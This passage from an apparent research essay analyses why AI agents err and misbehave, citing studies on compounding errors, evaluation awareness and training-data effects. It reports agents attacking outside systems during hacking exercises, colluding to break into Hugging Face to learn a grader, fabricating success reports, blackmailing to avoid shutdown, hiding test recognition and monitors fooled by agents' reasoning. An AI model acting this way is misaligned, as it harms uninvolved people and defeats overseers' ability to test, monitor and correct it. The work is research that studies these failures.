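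π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a) × P(win | a)^k,

so every move with a lower chance of winning becomes vanishingly rare compared with the best. For longer games, the proof works backwards from the last move. The later moves improve independently of the earlier ones, and the earlier ones then improve because good moves follow them.

The proof assumes that the player sees the full state of the game, that the original model gives every move some probability, and that learning from its games is exact. The last assumption can matter a lot. In the ten-round game, the odds of an opening diamond start at 1 to 256 and would need eight doublings to become even. A developer who collected a few hundred games in the first round might get none that opened with a diamond.

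Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on two small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. One learned from records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed and were known only to the experts. Since the experts never had to try again, the model learned to expect success as soon as it had flipped the last switches. Retraining it on its own games, with the failures labelled, cut a measure of this overconfidence from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy in finding the code barely changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play reached 0.05%, so most of this ability came from the expert records.

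The other model learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then had to play to win against an opponent who moved at random. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. When it moved first, its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees a fall only in the limit. But the better scores are weak evidence that retraining worked by reducing incoherence, because practising on won games could improve play in other ways.

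### Errors that lead to more errors

Reinforcement learning on scored tasks retrains a model on its own actions, and leading models now receive a great deal of it. If the theory is right, both flaws should have shrunk in the situations this training covers. They are more likely to remain in situations it rarely produces, such as a long history full of the model's own mistakes.

Long tasks are difficult even if errors are independent. When each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t, which falls to one half at

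t = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

If its error rate stays constant, a model has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models did worse than a constant error rate would predict, because their accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on.

The models in their test had a list of words with a number for each. Every turn named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models that answered without reasoning first, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse as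 the share of errors rose. The history was the same length in each case, so length can't explain the difference.

We would expect this if models treat their own answers as evidence about the author. Someone who has got the last ten sums wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, so a good predictor of text should continue with another error. This would also explain why making the models larger didn't help.

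Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce successful answers instead of likely continuations, as the theory of retraining predicts. But the software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led the models to treat each turn as new. Deleting old turns helped models that didn't reason, so the improvement may be partly due to what was in the context as well as to the training.

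In a similar experiment in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B process a ledger without reasoning and number each record. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of the model's earlier lines so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, although the records it could have counted were still in its context. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. Adding one to the last number is a sensible way to count, so this alone isn't a delusion, but it does show that the model relied on its own output as a record of the world without checking it.

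Stronger models also repeat their mistakes. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong solutions into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the model's own earlier answer or as a suggestion from the user. Performance fell by 38% on spatial mathematics problems and 40% on programming. In tests with smaller models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%. Models may adopt a user's wrong suggestion out of deference, so the combined figures don't measure delusion alone.

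Gemini 2.5 Pro could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, so reasoning may not always protect a model as it did in the running-total task. One difference is that Nam and colleagues asked the same question again, and a model is much more likely to reuse an earlier answer to the same question than an earlier total.

In their experiments on models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning on scored tasks did not solve the problem. When the researchers added invented mistakes to the training conversations, the models performed 43% to 60% better after a bad history than they did with ordinary training. A model that starts each training problem with no earlier conversation learns from its own attempts, but it gets little practice at continuing after a mistake.

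Evidence from longer tasks is less controlled. Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 runs by agents built on models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, which repaired software, operated a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, the agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the error. In the software and terminal tasks, where every step had a label, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

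That ratio doesn't prove that errors cause further errors, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose 5% of runs are on hard tasks and have 60% of their steps wrong, while the rest have 1% wrong. The ratio would then be above 20 even if no error affected the next step. To measure the effect, researchers would have to plant errors in some of these runs and compare them with unaltered copies, as Sinha and colleagues did with sums.

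*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes one way such errors could spread. An agent creates a table with a missing filter, or settles on a wrong diagnosis, and later steps reuse it as if it were correct. The final result can be consistent with everything the agent wrote and still be wrong. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something like their effect appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping test, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They caution that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

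Whether an agent recovers from its mistakes depends heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed the errors. Agents at a terminal more often noticed that something was wrong but had too little feedback to recover. This fits Ortega and colleagues' argument that informative observations limit the harm from delusions, although useful feedback would help an agent whatever the cause of its errors.

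Long-running business simulations such as Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a vending machine, are less useful for finding the cause. A falling bank balance could mean that the agent trusted its own false record of a delivery or that it set bad prices.

### Knowing the right move and making another

If an agent treats its past choices as an expert's, it should favour whatever it has chosen most often. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using Gemma 2 models and a set of ten buttons that gave different rewards. They gave the models histories in which one button had been pressed up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the button pressed most often 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time.

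Reinforcement learning reduced the copying. In histories with up to ten repetitions, the small model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but the rate stayed high when there were many repetitions. Schmied and colleagues attribute the copying to pretraining, because earlier programs that learned by imitation had developed the same "copycat" bias.

The larger model instead mostly stayed with the best button it had already tried, and in 50 presses it tried only about 65% of the ten buttons. The researchers then asked it to calculate a standard formula that adds a bonus to buttons with few presses, and to act on the result. Its calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time.

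Predictor-policy incoherence could explain this caution. Trying a new button, like opening with a diamond, helps only if later moves make good use of it, so an agent that chose as if a typical player would take over should explore too little. But an agent that cared only about the next reward would do the same. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could tell the model that a reliable algorithm will make all the later choices. A model that had been cautious because it expected poor later play should then explore more, while one that ignores the future should not change.

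The effect of reinforcement learning on exploration depends on the reward. When Schmied and colleagues gave the small model an extra point during training for each new button it tried, it tried 70% of the buttons instead of 50%. They tested no model above 27 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to current leading models.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports a similar weakness in environments with no hidden information or chance events. Agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, while agents that compared whole sequences of future moves recovered wherever the mistake occurred. Looking ahead would also solve the card game without retraining, because the model would find that it keeps playing diamonds to the end.

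A gap between knowing and doing can appear without any history to misread. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, placed gpt-oss-20b in a small maze where it had to fetch a key to open a door. At each of 3,194 decisions, the model saw the entire maze but none of its earlier moves. The researchers used probes to estimate where the model represented itself to be, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The gap is

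R = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)],

where a is the action taken, g the inferred value of the position it leads to, and E an average over the positions s that the model might be in. R is zero if the model chose the best action given what it represented.

R averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate answer and 0.268 after the model had reasoned. In three cases the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The averages are less reliable than these cases, because the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's choices before reasoning and 45% after it, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the inferred values. Still, a delusion about past actions that the model never saw can't explain why it walked into a wall it had just reported.

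### Behavioural chains

Cofnas describes behavioural chains in animals, in which completing one step creates the situation that triggers the next. The hunting sequence of Lorenz's cat is such a chain, since successful stalking brings a cat close enough to pounce. In a flat, the sequence fails because one step no longer leads to the next. The cat stalks shadows, pounces on balls of string, makes killing movements at random objects and eats from a dish.

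Records of work can leave out steps that an agent needs to take. A programmer reads an error message, edits the code, runs the tests and reports that they pass. The report usually follows a successful test, but the text may include only the edit and the report, so a model could learn to go straight from one to the other. Rahman and colleagues found agents that fabricated success, though training by a judge who never checks could also produce such reports. Requiring a test run before each report would help distinguish the causes. A model that learned to skip the test because the records omitted it should report a failure honestly once it sees the result, while a model rewarded for claiming success may still misreport it.

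The comparison helps find the points in a task where one step can follow another without the outcome that normally connects them, but it doesn't help explain auto-suggestive delusion. A cat that pounces on string has not inferred from its own pounce that the string is a mouse. Cofnas's chains break because the surroundings have changed, whereas the trading model fails while trading the same shares in the same market as the expert it learned from. A developer who looked for differences between the training data and the market would find none. Only the causal account identifies what has changed, which is that the model now doing the trading, unlike the expert, knows nothing about the price.

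The causal account also predicts that the error will shrink when the hidden facts become visible or the model trains on the results of its own actions. Neither prediction follows from the idea of a chain. Predictor-policy incoherence resembles the cat's behaviour even less, because a cat's drive to stalk doesn't depend on a forecast of how well another cat would pounce.

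## Real situations treated as tests, and tests recognised as tests

A model that trades but lacks the expert's knowledge still correctly represents that it is trading. An agent can also be wrong about the kind of situation it is in, for instance by mistaking a company's live server for part of an exercise. Cofnas counts such mistakes as a form of misrepresentation, and one of his examples involves people who play games for money.

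### Games without a second round

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. If strangers play anonymously and only once, rational choice theory predicts they will defect, because they have no reputation to protect and no later rounds in which defecting could hurt them. Yet about half of people cooperate, in effect giving money to a stranger.

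Cofnas reports Satoshi Kanazawa's explanation that our ancestors dealt with one another face to face and could never be sure they wouldn't meet again. On this account, the mental mechanisms that evolved for social exchange don't take anonymity or finality as inputs, so people play the laboratory game as if they were dealing with a neighbour. People may also cooperate because they care about strangers or follow a rule they learned as children. Or they may notice the promise of anonymity but doubt it, in which case stronger proof of anonymity should make them cooperate less.

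Agents may have a similar history. Developers train them largely on simulated websites and practice machines, where mistakes harm nobody. An agent that has met only practice targets has had little reason to learn what distinguishes a real one, or it may have learned the difference but expect simulations. In the second case, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the system is real = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

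If one training task in 1,000 involved a real system, the prior odds that a given task is real are 1 to 999. An observation that is 20 times as likely on a real system as in a simulation raises those odds only to about 1 to 50. Three such independent observations raise them to about 8 to 1 in favour of a real system. An agent trained mostly on simulations should therefore be slow to conclude that a system is real, but it should become less sure that it is in a simulation as evidence to the contrary accumulates.

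### Exercises with an open connection

Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access and didn't specify which systems were in scope. A configuration error had given the models internet access, and they attacked outsiders' systems. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on released models.

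| Model | How it described the outside systems | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise, though never as simulated | Entered an outsider's machine after trying and failing to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account |
| Internal research model | A sealed replica of the internet | Broke into one outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
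| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed |

Anthropic first described three of these cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It thought then that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise.

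Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps. It treated software scanners run by security companies as actors in the exercise.

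Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred steps and was near zero when the model published the software. It rose to about 30% after the program running the model replaced the transcript with a summary for the second time.

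The internal research model was more careful. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real but reached the wrong conclusion, as it did in 75% of reruns. It stopped when it recognised a company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. When Anthropic gave it a way to end the task without penalty, it always ended the task within four turns of losing its original target.

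Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to enter the system. More evidence that the company was real hardly changed its behaviour. A notice that access was forbidden reduced how often it engaged the system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero.

### A real person taken for a character

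Mythos 5 also misjudged its surroundings in a test where the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model tried to insert malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and it referred to the people it targeted as "personas".

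In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) resumed the episode from just before the attack, with another program simulating the responses. They edited the model's summary of its work so far to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

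Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

The models also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that an AI ran the project because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The team listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

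### Expectation, excuse or momentum

False instructions explain how Mythos 5 and the internal research model could come to believe that the internet was simulated. But they can't explain why Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm less often as signs of a real internet accumulated, because the instructions stayed the same. A strong expectation of simulations doesn't explain this either, because those signs should have weakened that expectation.

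The comparison between 79% and 1% is less decisive. The separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result without its context, so they hadn't read the false statement that there was no internet access. That statement may explain some of the difference. Anthropic could test this by showing copies the results with the original instructions but without the model's earlier actions.

Correcting Mythos 5's mistaken belief mostly didn't stop its attacks, though it should have if the belief caused them. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of samples in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of samples. Only a direct statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated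 alternative.

The internal research model's behaviour depended more on whether it believed the target was real. It always backed off when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never backed off when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated. The research model therefore fits Cofnas's category of misrepresentation better than Mythos 5 does. Opus 4.7 correctly represented the company as real but was wrong about having permission.

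A model's own recent actions also affected whether it stopped. A reminder of which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of samples when the reminder came last in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. This resembles the way models continue from their earlier errors, and could explain why facts placed in a summary had so little effect in the British experiment.

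Anthropic suggests that because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are uncertain. This assumption was correct in training but may be wrong in deployment. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model used the assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour, such as paying with a colleague's card. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable.

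The excuse became less common as training went on, which is evidence against the idea that training steadily rewarded it. But a model could learn to expect simulations without ever mentioning them. Anthropic found the incidents by searching a huge number of transcripts for harm, so we can't use them to tell whether the error is more common on real systems. The first of Lea and colleagues' criteria, a higher rate in the new environment, therefore remains untested.

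It is hard to tell whether the models expected a simulation or used the idea as an excuse, because believing in a simulation always helped them to continue. Researchers could reverse this with a task that the model may carry out only on a live system and must abandon on a test copy. If it is unclear which system the model is on, a model that expects simulations should still call it a copy and stop, while a model that reasons towards whatever lets it continue should call it real.

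The difference matters for oversight. When one of Anthropic's monitoring programs read Mythos 5's reasoning as well as its actions, it flagged only about 1% of the model's steps, because it too treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. With only the actions to read, it flagged about 50%.

### Agents that knew they had left the exercise

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did not mistake the platform for part of their exercise. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

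OpenAI had given each agent a task from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The instructions allowed the agent to exploit only one specified weakness in the target program and warned that any other approach would fail. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the required way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

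The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks without solving them. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answers improperly. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the answers alone would have earned full marks. The agents entered Hugging Face largely to learn how the imagined scorer worked.

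An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer. This was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts.

The agents often wrote that what they were doing was out of scope, and the investigators found no agent that concluded it was intended. "The user only authorizes target server," one reasoned. At least one agent refused to take part for ethical reasons, but such objections rarely changed what agents did. No agent tried to alert a person.

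Reward-seeking explains this behaviour better than a mistaken belief that the situation was simulated. That explanation also fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that models can adapt to what they believe a grader wants. In a simplified, simulated version of the attack, Anthropic found that none of its eight production models attacked Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed scoring carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

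Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help others, which an agent concerned with its own score would not be expected to do. Many of them thought they had already ruined that chance, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had sometimes been trained to collaborate. A habit of accepting requests from fellow agents may have carried over to requests from an unauthorised group, which would be another mismatch. This is a conjecture, because the investigation did not cover training.

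The agents still wrongly believed that a check existed, and they went to great lengths to satisfy it. But they got this belief from a document they had read, and nobody has shown that their training predisposed them to it.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers usually reproduce incidents like these in simulations, where a model is right to say its surroundings are fake. When Anthropic simulated the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said the situation was in some way fake. The newer models may be safer, or they may have been better at judging when the surroundings were real.

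*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, but less well than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied linear probes to the internal activations of six models. For each model, the best probe had a more than 70% chance of scoring a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen prompt from real use, compared with 50% for guessing.

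Testers most often look for test awareness in a model's written reasoning, which can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

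Donnelly and colleagues tried to make silent recognition measurable. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the recognition in its reasoning. With a prompt that restated this role, the copy used the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It did so on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test, so an exam-like format was evidently a strong cue. The team tried three kinds of interpretability method, and none could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal activity.

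The copy almost never used the sign in agentic tests, but it may still have recognised them. Even when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, it used the sign in only 6.3% of runs on one agentic test and 0.4% on another. The trained habit may not have carried over to agentic work.

A model may also recognise a test from unrealistic surroundings, such as messages from supposed colleagues that read like AI-written text, or from the task itself. Developers can make the surroundings more realistic by replaying real usage and adding a test request at the end, as *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes. Task cues are harder to remove. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many dangerous tasks are ones nobody yet uses these models for, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test.

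*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured how far realism can reduce evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 showed signs of it roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In simulated deployments, all the measured rates were within 2.6 times those in real use.

Models also suspect tests in real conversations. In a collection of chats with real users, the original Qwen3.5-27B remarked in 9.5% of cases that someone might be evaluating it, and some of those users probably were. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity. When a model remarks that someone is trying to get round its safeguards, a program that looks for evaluation awareness may count the remark.

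### What recognition changes

Test recognition matters for safety if it changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes for real and in 1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, they will show misbehaviour at a rate of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%,

although the rate in real use is close to 10%.

The evidence on whether recognising a test changes real models' behaviour is mixed. Schoen and colleagues (2025), cited in *Xeno-Interpretability*, studied covert actions, which a model takes against its instructions and hides. They found that reasoning about being tested reduced such actions, and that removing this reasoning could increase them. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), cited by Donnelly and colleagues, altered models' internal awareness of being tested and found effects that differed between models in both direction and size. Knecht and colleagues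 (2026) added or removed remarks about testing and found at most small effects on open models' answers.

One reason for the disagreement may be that models respond differently to different kinds of test. In the British experiments, models that suspected a test of their alignment generally did not attack, which may partly explain why Opus 5.5 attacked so rarely. The models that attacked in Anthropic's simulations had decided that their surroundings were fake and that no one could be harmed. A model may therefore behave better when it thinks someone is testing its conduct and worse when it thinks it is in a hacking exercise. A single score for evaluation awareness combines these two beliefs.

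Models sometimes believe they are in a simulation when they are in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

### Changing one feature of a scene at a time

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment by some of the same researchers, tested which features of a situation affect behaviour. It collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. Each workplace gave the model an opportunity to do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI or marking a security warning as spam.

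The researchers varied 12 features independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goal and its users' wishes. The others included the date, irrelevant filler and instructions to act independently. The statistical model was

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c_1 + … + c_12)),

where b is a baseline for each model and workplace, and each c is the effect of one feature's current setting. An increase of 0.69 in any c doubles the odds of misbehaviour, which raises a 1% rate to about 2% and a 50% rate to about 67%.

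Goals stated in the instructions, goal conflicts, warnings against misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence had the largest effects. Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of behaviour, and the strategic share did not clearly rise or fall in more capable models. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, but the reason could be harmless. In one workplace, when recent Claude models failed to send an email as instructed, they had often stopped to ask the user for clarification.

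Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to conspicuous features of the story than to the consequences of their actions. That would resemble Kanazawa's account of people who respond to a social exchange but not to the fact that it will never be repeated. But the researchers often described a conflict or threat over several paragraphs and gave subtler clues about whether an action would work, which models may have missed.

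The researchers varied the label that models used to mark their reasoning. One label, "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", is unusually common in published alignment tests, and it had a small but detectable effect on the behaviour of the most capable models. The team reads this as support for a suspicion among researchers that models learn in training to associate the label with tests and act differently when they see it.

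Evaluation awareness was harder to predict than misbehaviour. In the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflicts and threats at most doubled the odds that a model would mention being tested, although the team had expected a much larger effect. Oversight and the chance of success mattered about as much. Both this awareness and the way the team built the workplaces make it less certain that the results apply to real use. Early versions of the workplaces produced almost no misbehaviour, so the researchers revised them until it appeared. They tried each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, which makes comparisons between features fairer but doesn't make the workplaces more typical of the work that agents do.

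## What happens when the training data are changed

Järviniemi and colleagues varied the scenarios they put models in but did not change the training. Retraining a model on altered data can show how a disposition arose, which is the last of Lea and colleagues' criteria for a mismatch. Biologists can't do the same for humans, because they can't rerun human evolution with famine or malaria removed.

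### Descriptions of AI in the corpus

The web contains a great deal of text about AI, and much of it concerns machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. When a prompt describes a model as an AI assistant, the model may behave like the machines in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend.

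Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text per model. The first corpus was ordinary web text. The team removed most text about AI from the second, using a keyword list that flagged about 9% of the data. For the other two, they added invented documents to ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs facing high-stakes decisions and choosing well in one corpus and badly in the other.

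The models then chose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action before any post-training.

| Corpus | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
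| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every covered scenario, so a model could do well on those scenarios by memorizing nearly identical stories. The uncovered scenarios are a better test, and there good examples still cut harmful choices from 40% to 6%, but bad examples made no difference.

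The evidence that existing writing about AI does harm therefore comes mainly from the filtered model. It chose the harmful option less often, which fits the idea, but the filter also removed neutral writing about AI. In every scenario the harmful option offered the AI something useful, such as resources or protection from shutdown, and a model trained on little text about AI may not have identified that benefit. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model on each corpus. Models of this size can't work as agents, so the scores measure what a model predicts an assistant would choose, which may differ from what an agent would do.

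### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic has linked fiction about AI to misconduct by agents. In one of its tests, a Claude model has access to a company's email. The emails show that an engineer is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

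Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three possible causes of the blackmail in a longer account, also called *Teaching Claude Why*. The rewards in safety training might have encouraged it by accident, training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have had a gap. They favour the third explanation. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, and they think it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining when it was in an agentic setting. In their view, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would, a pattern it had most likely learned from science fiction.

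This explanation attributes the misconduct to a mismatch, since the conditions that shaped the model's good conduct did not include acting with tools. Several findings support it. When Anthropic repeated a small version of its safety training, misconduct fell slightly, which counts against the idea that the rewards had encouraged it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, although the stories did not target blackmail. Training on a larger collection that also included documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have) cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

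The success of this remedy doesn't show that science fiction about AI caused the blackmail, because good stories might improve a model's conduct even if it had learned about blackmail from crime novels or the news. A more direct test would be to remove science fiction about AI from the training data of a model as capable as Claude and repeat the scenario, but that would be very expensive.

Adding training data that resemble a failed test may not be enough to fix a gap in coverage. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of it declining to misbehave in scenarios very similar to the test, and misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. Chats in which Claude advised users who faced their own dilemmas worked as well with 3 million tokens as the similar scenarios did with 85 million.

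The reasons in the answers evidently mattered more than how similar the setting was. One could reconcile this with a mismatch explanation by arguing that the relevant environment for honest conduct is moral reasoning, whoever faces the dilemma, but that argument is easier to make after seeing the result.

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, this is weak evidence of a general improvement, because both were trained on scenarios similar to the test. In situations very different from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than later models.

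### How much survives later training

What a model learns from descriptions of AI can persist through post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same further training on demonstrations and preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose harmful actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added examples of AI behaving well.

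The timing of the good examples mattered little. In another comparison after post-training, a model that had seen them only in the last 1% of its earlier training chose harmful actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen about ten times as many, spread over the whole corpus.

Unlike the developers of leading models, Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning on scored tasks. Kutasov and colleagues did, and the models first trained on the constitution documents kept their lead throughout. But the tasks in that run rewarded harmless conduct, which the documents also encouraged.

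*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites less encouraging work by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, in which such effects tended to disappear when models were trained on reasoning. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining on selected documents. To find out when its effects break down, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They wrote documents in which these AIs either follow a charter of fairness rules or pick the cheapest crew.

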